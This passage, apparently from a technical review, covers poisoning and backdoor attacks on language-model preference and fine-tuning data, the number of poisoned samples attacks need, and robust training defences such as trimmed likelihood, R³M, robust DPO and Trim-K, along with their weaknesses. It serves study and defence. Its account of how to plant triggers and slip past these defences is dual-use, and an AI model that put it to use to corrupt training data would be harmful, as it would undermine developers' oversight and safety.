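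The change makes the poison harder to find by searching the training data. Each angry sentence appears only two to four times, so counting repeated strings is unlikely to help. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a 1-billion-parameter model with 10% poison. The most effective, which merges the poisoned model with another, reduced the attack's success rate from 75.8% to 53.2%. They also asked GPT-5.2 to review the training examples. It caught more of the poison and raised fewer false alarms when they told it what kind of trigger to look for.

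Testing the finished model should reveal this backdoor more easily than one triggered by a secret word, because the developer doesn't have to guess any of the attacker's sentences. At a 1% poisoning rate, angry messages triggered the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B 71.8% of the time, whether or not their topics appeared in the attacker's collection. A safety test that repeated each violent request in several emotional tones would therefore have a good chance of exposing it.

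## Whether more honest data dilutes an attack

A developer could try to protect against hostile raters by collecting more honest comparisons. This helps if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, because doubling the honest data then doubles the number of corrupted examples the attacker needs. If the attack needs only a fixed number of corrupted examples, the extra data doesn't help, and the tolerable share of malicious data shrinks as the dataset grows. Most of the experiments described so far don't show which case applies, because they varied the amount of corrupted data in a dataset of fixed size.

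### The same 250 documents at every scale

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the poisoned share of the data from the effect of the number of poisoned samples. However, its experiments used text documents and example answers, with no comparisons, raters or reward model.

The main experiment involved pretraining language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document was a passage of normal text followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every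 model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. To check this, Souly and colleagues trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. They also varied the amount of clean data much more widely while keeping the model the same, by training Llama 3.1 8B on SFT datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each dataset included poisoned examples that taught the model to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The size of the dataset again had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. According to their fitted curve, an 80% success rate would need about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and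 about 34 in one of 100,000.

The result was similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a trigger that made it answer in German. At all three dataset sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The curves fitted to these runs give 32 to 37 instead, so they are better evidence of a trend than of exact counts. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered more than dataset size. Across the settings tried, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90.

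For every poisoned example in the Llama experiment, the dataset contained exactly one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless instructions. The larger datasets therefore had no more refusals than the smaller ones with the same number of poisoned examples. The experiment shows that harmless instructions don't dilute a jailbreak, but it didn't test whether 100,000 refusals would.

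Another of their tests suggests that the content of the clean data matters a lot. They took GPT-3.5 models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000, and trained them further on German questions answered in English. A hundred of these clean examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. Timing may explain part of this, because the clean examples came after the poisoned ones instead of being mixed in with them. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the harmless data that followed also eventually removed the backdoor, but that took around 100,000 examples.

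### Bounds that grow with the honest dataset

For preference data, the closest thing to an answer in theory comes from Nika and colleagues, whose attacker adds invented pairs to $n$ honest ones in order to force a chosen behaviour. Suppose that rewards are a weighted sum of an answer's features and that $\omega$ is a set of weights that would produce the target behaviour. With one answer per prompt, an attack on RLHF then needs at most about

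$$\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + 2n\lVert\omega\rVert}{0.28}$$

added pairs, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The bound grows in proportion to $n$, and so does their corresponding bound for DPO.

These upper bounds guarantee that some attack of that size exists, but a much smaller one might also work. Yang and colleagues say the result shows that the attacker needs a number of pairs that scales linearly with the dataset, but the theorems don't establish that. In the proofs, the size of the attack depends on how strongly the honest comparisons pull away from the target. The $n$ appears because Nika and colleagues replace that pull with its largest possible value. If the honest data already favour the target, the attacker needs no pairs. Another of their bounds for RLHF divides by a measure of how well the honest pairs cover every direction in the feature space, so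 it becomes infinite, and therefore uninformative, when the honest data leave out a direction.

To prove that dilution protects, one would need a lower bound that grows with $n$. Nika and colleagues have a lower bound for DPO, but it shrinks:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2 - n.$$

Here $m$ is the number of added pairs, $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target model and the reference model, and $\epsilon'$ is the error that the attacker will accept. Subtracting $n$ treats every honest comparison as if it helped move the model towards the target. If λ = 1, the distance is 10 and the error is negligible, the bound is about $360 - n$. The attacker must then add at least 260 pairs when there are 100 honest comparisons, but with 1,000 the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

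Nika and colleagues note this and consider it a mild restriction, since attackers usually want behaviour far from the reference model's. But for a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, the size of Rando and Tramèr's, the distance would have to exceed 109 units in a model whose feature vectors have length at most one. Nika and colleagues' theory therefore leaves open whether the required number grows with the dataset.

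### Why the theory favours DPO and the experiments do not

The same paper concludes that DPO resists attack better than RLHF when the target lies far from the reference model. Most experiments found the reverse, including the one with the half-percent attack in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, which attributes DPO's weakness to its being a form of supervised learning.

The disagreement probably comes from what the theory leaves out. Nika and colleagues assume that the second stage of RLHF finds the best possible language model for the learned reward. In practice, PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only after the model has sampled it, and this seems to have been the main obstacle for attackers. Their version of DPO is also protected by a penalty of strength λ on moving the parameters away from the reference model's, which the usual DPO loss lacks. Setting λ to zero reduces the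 lower bound to $-n$ and removes the advantage they derive for DPO. A large honest dataset also removes that advantage, even when λ is positive, because the bound subtracts $n$.

### Outvoting honest raters or filling a gap

A model with a single feature shows how a fixed share and a fixed number can both be right. Let the feature be anything that one answer in a pair has and the other lacks, such as a warning or a brand name. Suppose that $n$ honest comparisons differ in this feature and that a share $p$ of them go to the answer without it. That side then leads by $np - n(1-p)$ votes, so an attacker who wants to cancel the preference must add

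$$n(2p-1)$$

opposed comparisons. At $p = 0.7$ this is 400 for every 1,000 honest ones. A dataset ten times as large requires ten times as many, and the attacker's share at the tipping point stays at 29%. Dilution works here exactly as a developer would hope.

Now suppose that no honest comparison differs in the feature. The attacker has nobody to outvote and only has to move the feature's score $w$ away from zero against the penalty λ. With $m$ comparisons that all favour the feature, the push on $w$ is $m/(1+e^{w})$ and the penalty pulls back with a force of $\lambda w$, so the score settles where

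$$m = \lambda\, w\,(1+e^{w}).$$

With λ = 1, a lead of two points takes 17 comparisons. The size of the honest dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 17 would do among 1,000 honest comparisons or a million. (This assumes that training adds up the loss over all comparisons. If it averages the loss and keeps the penalty fixed, more honest data makes the penalty relatively stronger and dilution returns. In a single pass through the data in batches of fixed size, without a penalty, each poisoned comparison pushes once, however many others there are.)

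Most attacks fall between these extremes. If one honest comparison in a hundred involves the feature, the attacker must cancel 40 votes in a dataset of 10,000 and 4,000 in a dataset of a million. Adding a million comparisons about other subjects doesn't change how many votes the attacker must cancel.

This suggests a way to reconcile Souly and colleagues with Nika and colleagues, although neither paper proposes it. The number of corrupted examples an attacker needs grows with the amount of honest data relevant to the planted behaviour, and hardly at all with the rest. Random web text almost never contains the secret trigger, so 20 times as much of it does not make the attack harder. The upper bounds for preference data grow with $n$ because they cover the case where every honest comparison opposes the target.

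One result on real comparisons is consistent with this. When Baumgärtner and colleagues made reward models favour mentions of a chosen name, their Reddit dataset was eight times the size of the Anthropic one, but they added only twice as many pairs to it. One would expect this if few honest comparisons in either dataset give any information about the name. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and neither number of added pairs is a measured minimum needed for the attack.

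The near-constant number prompted Seddik and Seddik (2026) to study a simple classifier in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, and their conclusion is less extreme. In their model the poisoned share always matters, but the attacker can make up for a smaller share with a stronger trigger, one that changes the input more. Cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the classifier's internal features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if it learns its features from the data, as modern networks do. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case.

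The share of malicious examples matters in their model because honest examples vary at random in the direction of the trigger, and each one gives the classifier a little evidence that this direction doesn't predict the label. In their formula for fixed features, the trigger strength an attack needs is proportional to the amount of this variation. If honest examples didn't vary in that direction at all, even a faint trigger would work at any malicious share. A trigger word that no honest rater types comes close to this case.

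For a trigger like this, a larger dataset can make the developer worse off. A company that hires ten times as many raters will probably also hire ten times as many hostile ones. Suppose that corrupting a reward model takes about 200 triggered comparisons regardless of dataset size, roughly the number that Rando and Tramèr used at their lowest rate. A group that supplies 0.5% of the comparisons has just enough in a dataset of 40,000. In a dataset of 400,000, the same share is 2,000 comparisons, ten times what the group needs.

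### The evidence from PPO

Rando and Tramèr seem to contradict this. They concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples, because two passes of PPO at 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%.

Their test doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoning rate. The second pass repeated the same 1,280 or so prompts, so the model still trained on fewer distinct prompts than at 5%. The reward model was also less thoroughly corrupted because it had learned from fewer poisoned comparisons. They always poisoned part of one fixed dataset, so a higher rate also meant more poisoned comparisons.

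Even so, the rate may matter in PPO, and the reconciliation gives a reason to expect it. The honest prompts in their main runs all came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and learning to refuse them probably carries over in part to triggered requests. This honest data therefore opposes the planted behaviour, whereas the harmless instructions that Souly and colleagues added to their datasets mostly didn't.

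A direct test would hold the poison at 2,130 comparisons and raise the honest ones from 40,000 to 400,000. One run would add comparisons on harmful requests, the other would add comparisons on unrelated subjects, and both would reuse all the prompts in PPO. If the reconciliation is right, the added harmful requests should weaken the backdoor considerably more than the unrelated comparisons. The unrelated ones would still make triggered prompts rarer in PPO, so with a fixed number of training steps they could weaken it too. If both weakened it equally, the backdoor's strength would depend on the poisoned share of the data, whatever the subject of the honest comparisons.

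### An attacker who can only flip labels

An attacker who can't add comparisons can only flip the labels on pairs already in the dataset. If no answer in the data mentions a brand, no amount of flipping can teach a preference for it, but a few added pairs could.

Where honest comparisons do bear on the target, more of them provably help. The minimum number of flips that Yang and colleagues proved for simplified DPO is proportional to the honest data's pull away from the target. That pull is a sum over comparisons, so it grows with the relevant honest data. In the one-feature example, let the feature count as +1 when an answer has it and −1 when it doesn't, and let the attacker aim for indifference. The bound then comes to

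$$n\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

or 200 flips per 1,000 comparisons at $p = 0.7$, the same threshold that counting votes gave for hand-picked flips. Unlike the upper bounds for added pairs, this bound shows that an attack needs more corruption as the relevant data grow.

Since every flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, the attacker must pick comparisons whose shifts add up to the right total. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, and often no set works. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can succeed. These conditions depend largely on how similar the comparisons are. Ten flips in the same direction shift the gradient ten times as far as one flip, while ten flips in unrelated directions shift it only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as far. The same number of flips can therefore shift the gradient much further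 in a dataset full of near-copies than in a varied one of the same size. Wu and colleagues needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels in the safety data, which had many near-copies.

A developer could use these conditions to certify a dataset, but only against a target behaviour specified in advance and only for the simplified class of language models. The paper's experiments don't establish a tolerable share either. In one, the researchers chose 7 of 50 real comparisons, calculated the effect of flipping them, and tested whether their two search methods could find the set. Both found all seven, and a model trained with DPO on the flipped labels ended up close to the target and clearly away from the clean model. This shows that the search can work at a small scale when a solution is known to exist, but an attacker who chooses their own target can't be sure that one does.

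### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an otherwise unsuccessful attack succeed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of a copy of itself even when the output looks unrelated. Every prompt for these lists included the same first name, which served as the trigger. After training on 5,000 of the lists, the model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists generated from prompts with other names, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger name, and never otherwise.

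Longer training doesn't explain the difference, since training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. The effect doesn't depend on copying from another model either. The researchers trained models on 600 examples that gave outdated bird names, again with a trigger name in the prompt. At most 10% of the answers to prompts with the trigger name took on a nineteenth-century manner. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Google's Gemma.

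Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves. The task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute the unusual behaviour to either one, and it tends to choose the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule that out. Clarke and colleagues express this in a small regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger calls up is

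$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task, and $a$ and $c$ are constants that reflect how strongly training resists change. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. The last result is consistent with the experiments, in which replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to zero.

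These too are SFT examples, and none of the work discussed here shows the effect with comparisons. But preference data has the right structure for it. A rater who plants a trigger reverses the label on harmful requests that contain it, while honest raters label thousands of similar requests without it. Those honest labels could help the reward model learn that only the trigger reverses the preference. The backdoor would then be more precise, and so harder to notice, but no weaker.

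The effect has limits. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German habit. More clean data weakened the effect again when the poisoned share was so low that a typical training batch contained less than one poisoned example. Clarke and colleagues warn that between those limits, testing suspicious data in isolation can be misleading. A developer who trains a trial model on one supplier's data might see nothing wrong, and the backdoor could appear only after that data is mixed with everyone else's honest data.

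## Training methods that discard or discount suspect comparisons

A developer who suspects that some comparisons are malicious can change the training method instead of collecting more honest data. Some methods leave out the comparisons that the reward model fits worst, or those that could do the most damage if flipped. Others keep every comparison but limit how much each one can influence the model. Several of these methods have proofs that hold no matter which comparisons the attacker corrupts.

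### Trimmed likelihood step by step

Ordinary training looks for the reward model that makes all the recorded votes as probable as possible. Mandal and colleagues let the method ignore a share ε of the votes and choose for itself which ones to ignore:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{i \in S} \log P_\theta(o_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $o_i$ is a recorded vote, $S$ is the set of comparisons kept, and θ represents the reward model's parameters. Statisticians call this approach trimmed likelihood. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the procedure alternates between keeping the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that are most probable under the current reward model and refitting the model to them. It stops when another round barely improves the fit.

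Suppose that raters dislike factual errors and that an answer gains θ points for each error it avoids. In one of eight comparisons, a malicious rater picked the answer with three more errors. The developer sets ε to one eighth, so the method drops one comparison per round.

| The chosen answer had | Comparisons | Probability after the first fit | Decision | Probability after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
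| 3 fewer errors | 1 | 79% | keep | 99% |
| 2 fewer errors | 2 | 71% | keep | 95% |
| 1 fewer error | 3 | 61% | keep | 81% |
| 1 more error | 1 | 39% | keep | 19% |
| 3 more errors | 1 | 21% | drop | 1% |

Fitting all eight votes gives θ = 0.44. The malicious vote is the least probable under this fit, so the method drops it, and refitting the other seven gives θ = 1.46. The next round drops the same vote, so the procedure stops. The malicious vote had reduced the estimated value of accuracy by 70%. The method could identify it because the other votes were enough to show that errors count against an answer.

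Mandal and colleagues consider an attacker who can rewrite answers as well as flip labels, but the alternating procedure works only against flipped labels. They therefore use part of the data to estimate how comparisons normally vary, rescale the features accordingly, and filter out comparisons with extreme values before trimming.

The last step is to choose a policy, the model that acts or answers. Many reward models may fit the trimmed data almost equally well. Unless the honest data are very thorough, Mandal and colleagues collect these reward models in a confidence set that grows with ε, then choose the policy whose worst score across the set is highest. This pessimism keeps the policy away from answers that score well under some plausible reward models and badly under others.

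### What the proofs guarantee

A comparison gives information about a feature only if its two answers differ in that feature. Coverage describes how well the honest comparisons vary in the ways that matter for the final policy. If $x$ is the difference between two answers' features, this variation is measured by Σ, the average of $xx^\top$ over the data, and $w^\top \Sigma w$ is the variation in direction $w$.

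Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on how far the trained policy's true reward falls below that of a target policy, such as the best one.

| Coverage assumption | What it requires of the honest comparisons | Growth of the loss | Factor at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | They vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction | nearly ε | 0.01 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | They meet the condition in the next row, and the target's average features avoid poorly covered directions | √ε | 0.1 |
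| Low relative condition number | In every direction, they vary at least a fixed fraction as much as comparisons involving the target's answers would | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

The factors leave out constants. The first, "nearly ε", stands for $\varepsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which is 0.086 at ε = 1%, only slightly below the 0.1 in the second row. The difference becomes large only at much lower rates, such as ε = 0.01%, where the two factors are 0.002 and 0.01.

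The uniform-coverage theorem also requires the minimum variation, ξ, to be at least 5ε. Feature vectors have a limited length, so a dataset with many features cannot vary much in every direction. For single answers whose feature vectors have length at most one, ξ is at most $4/d$ with $d$ features, which limits ε to $0.8/d$. This limit is 0.8% with 100 features and 0.02% with 4,096, a typical number for the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter language model.

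All three bounds assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features and that the developer knows an upper limit on ε. They also assume enough data to make ordinary sampling error negligible. Real reward models learn their own features, and Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a preliminary grid-world simulation.

Collecting more comparisons at the same poisoning rate ε doesn't remove the loss, because the terms that contain ε don't shrink as $N$ grows. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) explains that a known lower bound for learning from numerical rewards carries over to comparisons, so in the worst case every method loses at least an amount proportional to ε. Under uniform coverage, the best upper bounds have the same dependence on ε. Under weaker coverage, they depend on √ε instead, so a gap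 remains between the upper and lower bounds.

### Plain training against flipped labels

Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that these guarantees depend on trimming. Their attacker can inspect the dataset and flip up to a fraction ε of the labels but can't alter the answers, much like a malicious hired rater. They prove that ordinary maximum likelihood without trimming then loses an amount proportional to ε under uniform coverage. The loss is proportional to √ε under a low relative condition number, which is better than the ε^(1/4) that Mandal and colleagues proved for their stronger attacker.

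The proof relies on a property of the Bradley–Terry loss. A vote pushes on the score gap with a force between zero and one, so flipping a share ε of the votes can change the average push by at most ε. How far that moves the reward model depends on how firmly the honest data hold it in place. With unlimited data, the part of the loss due to corruption is at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{\gamma\,\xi}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}},$$

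where rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$. If $B$ is 2, γ is about 0.105 and no policy can lose more than 4 points. In Zhou and colleagues' scaling, ξ is at most 0.01 with 100 features. The bound then falls below 4 only when ε is below about 0.1%. At higher rates it promises nothing that wasn't already certain. Results of this kind show how the loss grows with ε, but they don't provide a percentage that a developer could rely on.

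The factor $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that the 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' proof dropped this factor because of a reversed inequality. The bound in the July 2026 revision includes an exponential factor.

In theory, DPO also has a much stronger coverage requirement than RLHF. RLHF with pessimism needs honest comparisons that cover the target policy. Standard DPO has no pessimistic step, so its guarantee needs those comparisons to cover every policy that training could reach.

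### Privacy, several agents and online learning

Some developers may protect raters' privacy by flipping each label at random with a known probability $f$ before storing it. Training can correct for these flips by scaling up each label's influence by a factor of $1/(1-2f)$. Zhou and colleagues show that this correction also amplifies the corruption if an attacker changes labels after the random flips. The corruption term in the bound then grows by the same factor, which is about 2.2 when $f$ is 27%. The term doesn't grow if the attacker acts before the flips, because the malicious labels are then randomly flipped too.

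Their experiment supports the same conclusion, although it is small. They trained GPT2-large, an older language model, on 1,697 synthetic choices between cautious and risky uses of money, and corrupted a random 10% of the labels. With $f$ at 27%, the trained model beat its SFT version 69.6% of the time when corruption came first and 65.4% when it came second. With $f$ at 38%, it won 64.4% and 58.6% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the two steps, as they applied them, leave more wrong labels in one order than in the other (about 34% versus 32% when $f$ is 27%).

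The same rates appear when several agents share an environment and each has its own reward. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) fit a trimmed reward model for each agent. They then add up how much each agent could gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. This total grows nearly in proportion to ε under uniform coverage, and with √ε when the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by a single agent. It also grows with the number of agents. Finding the equilibrium takes an impractical amount of computation unless one accepts a looser kind of equilibrium.

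In online learning, the system collects comparisons as it goes, so it is natural to count flips instead of fixing a share. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to flip at most $C$ labels over $K$ rounds. Their system cares about the average result in the worst share ρ of cases. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, they bound the total loss over all rounds by a multiple of

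$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\rho}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\rho},$$

where κ measures how sharply votes respond to differences in reward. A hundred flips add the same amount to this bound over a million rounds as over ten thousand, so their effect on the average round fades. If the flips instead make up a fixed share of the rounds, the average loss they cause doesn't fade. A system that looks only at the worst 5% of cases has a corruption term 20 times as large as one that looks at the overall average.

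Ni and Lai's method gives less weight to comparisons in directions where the system has little information, because a flipped label there would move the estimate most. It sets each weight before seeing the label, so an attacker can't influence the weight by choosing the label. In simulations with four kinds of adversarial attack, the weighted method consistently had lower total loss than an unweighted version.

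### Limiting what one comparison can do

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own correction, $\delta_i$. Their method, R³M, models the probability of a recorded vote as

$$P_i = \sigma(r_c - r_r + \delta_i)$$

and adds a penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to the loss, which keeps most corrections at exactly zero. A positive correction means that the rater's vote probably had some cause other than the quality of the answers. For fixed scores, the best correction is

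$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - (r_c - r_r),\; 0\right\},$$

so computing it adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

Substituting this back into the loss shows that R³M caps the force with which each vote pushes on the scores. A vote to which the reward model gives probability $P$ normally has force $1-P$, but under R³M it has force $1-P$ or λ, whichever is smaller. A surprising vote still counts, but its force stops growing once it reaches λ. With λ at 0.3, a vote against an answer that leads by two points outweighs only two or three votes for it, instead of seven.

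The accompanying theorem is weaker support for the method than it seems. It bounds the squared error in the rewards by a multiple of $(s+m)/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted comparisons among $n$ and $m$ is the number of prompt-and-answer pairs to score. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean data if $s$ is no larger than $m$. With more corruption the error is larger, but it still shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$. At a fixed poisoning rate, an error of order √ε remains. But the theorem uses a penalty that corresponds to λ = 1 in the formulas above, and no vote has a force greater than one, so every correction is zero and R³M is identical to plain training. The theorem therefore matches Zhou and colleagues' result for plain training and does not cover the settings that people would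 use.

The experiments did use smaller values. In simulated robot tasks, one type of error flipped the labels on the pairs in each batch with the largest difference in true reward. For the HalfCheetah robot, the table shows the return as a share of what training on the true reward achieved.

| Clearest pairs flipped | Plain training | R³M |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
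| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

R³M did better in nearly all the robot experiments, which also included near-random labels and raters who gave too much weight to recent events. But at 25% neither method produced a useful robot. The researchers also tuned both methods using the robots' true performance, which a developer who relies on raters can't observe directly.

For language, the researchers applied the correction to DPO on Llama 2 7B, using unmodified public datasets. The judge, Claude 3, preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's 64.1% of the time for dialogue and 62.1% for summaries, up from 59.9% and 57.7% with plain DPO. Each figure comes from 800 prompts, so sampling error is nearly two percentage points. R³M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude 3 agreed with the original rater less often on these.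 Some may be mistakes, but others may be honest votes from people with unusual taste. R³M also beat plain DPO when the researchers flipped extra labels at random, but they didn't test it on language data against an attacker with a goal.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, the noise-corrected version described earlier, replaces the loss for each comparison with

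$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where $z$ is the model's score gap in favour of the recorded winner and $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss. If every label flips with probability ε, independently of everything else, the errors cancel on average and training behaves as if the labels were clean. Zhou and colleagues credit the original paper with a proof that the error falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons in the general case, and improve this to the square root for simplified language models. In their GPT2-large experiment, robust DPO beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time when 38% of the labels were random flips, against 60.4% for plain DPO. Results varied by several percentage points between runs.

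The same correction can help an attacker. At ε = 30%, the formula counts each comparison 1.75 times as recorded and subtracts it 0.75 times in reverse. A recorded vote then always pushes with a force between 0.75 and 1.75, compared with a force between 0 and 1 in plain DPO. For one kind of comparison, training settles where the predicted probability of the leading answer is

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

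with $q$ the answer's share of the recorded votes. This correctly turns 58% back into 70% when 30% of the labels are random flips. But if $q$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, the formula gives a probability above one, and the score gap keeps growing until something else stops it. Comparisons with a secret trigger, on which all the votes agree, are always in this position. The correction also never changes which answer leads, because the result exceeds one half exactly when $q$ does.

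### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, make no attempt to detect bad votes. They use their earlier finding that, for a simplified class of language models, flipping a label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount. The size of that shift,

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i,y_c) - \psi(x_i,y_r)\rVert,$$

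depends only on how much the features ψ of the two answers differ, and it is the same whichever answer won. Their Trim-K method removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s_i$, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft Trim-K keeps them but gives the comparison with rank $r \le K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, so the most dangerous count least.

They prove that whichever $K$ labels an attacker flips, the training gradient stays within a fixed distance of the clean one. In its simplest form, that distance is

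$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ are the largest shifts in order and δ is the largest shift among the comparisons that remain. For plain DPO, the worst possible attack moves the gradient by at most $\frac1N\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}$, which is only part of the expression above. This guarantee for Trim-K is therefore never better than the corresponding guarantee for doing nothing. If all the shifts are equal and $K$ is 30% of the data, it is more than three times as large. Yang and colleagues also give a sharper bound that can be smaller, and they note that their guarantees don't rank one method above another.

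Their experiments are more informative, since they used both random and targeted flips. They trained a linear policy on fixed text features from 160,000 comparisons in the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. One attack flipped the labels with the largest $s_i$. The other chose flips that would push the policy in the opposite direction to honest training. The table shows the KL divergence, over 100 candidate answers, between each policy and the one that plain DPO learns from clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. DR-DPO weights each comparison in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to the recorded vote. WDPO, another existing variant, guards against changes in the population that supplies the data. The penalty in two of the rows discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

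| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Largest-shift flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
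| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO cut the damage from random flips to a quarter but nearly quadrupled the damage from targeted ones. A developer who had tested it only on random errors would have wrongly concluded that it protects against an attacker. Trim-K removed every flipped comparison in the attack it was designed for. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest ones, and did worse than plain DPO.

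The penalty prevented most of the damage from targeted flips, and trimming reduced the remaining damage by only 9%. WDPO stayed closest to the clean policy under targeted flips, but it was almost as far from that policy when there was no attack. A method can look robust because it learns something slightly different from what honest raters wanted, whether or not it is attacked.

That drawback matters more when there are fewer bad votes. In further experiments with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, the methods with a penalty beat plain DPO when targeted flips made up 20% or 30% of the labels. At 5%, a rate that would already be alarming in a real workforce, they did worse than plain DPO on all three datasets. On the Anthropic data, for example, plain DPO ended up 0.015 from the clean policy, while Trim-K with a penalty ended up 0.039 away. These figures use only two candidate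 answers, so they aren't comparable with the table.

The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. The shifts $s_i$ depend only on the text, so an attacker with access to the dataset and the features could calculate which comparisons Trim-K would remove, and flip others instead.

### Why consistent poison survives

Methods that drop surprising votes work when the honest comparisons establish a pattern that the malicious ones break, as in the example with factual errors. The honest comparisons establish no such pattern for a secret trigger, because none of them contains it. The honest data therefore do not vary in the direction that represents "the trigger is present and the answer is harmful", so the minimum variation ξ is zero and uniform coverage fails. If the policy will face prompts with the trigger, the relative condition number is infinite, because it divides by the honest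 variation in that direction.

If ordinary users never type the trigger, the weaker coverage conditions can still hold, but the bound applies to the average reward on ordinary prompts, where the backdoor does nothing. A model could satisfy the bound and still comply with every harmful request that contains the trigger.

Trimming may also remove the wrong comparisons. Suppose 500 of 100,000 comparisons contain a trigger and all favour the harmful answer, while honest raters split 70 to 30 on everything else. A reward model that has learned the trigger assigns a probability near 100% to the 500 malicious votes and about 30% to the roughly 30,000 honest minority votes. If the developer discards the least probable 1%, all the discarded votes are honest. This may be why discarding the comparisons that were hardest to fit failed in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments.

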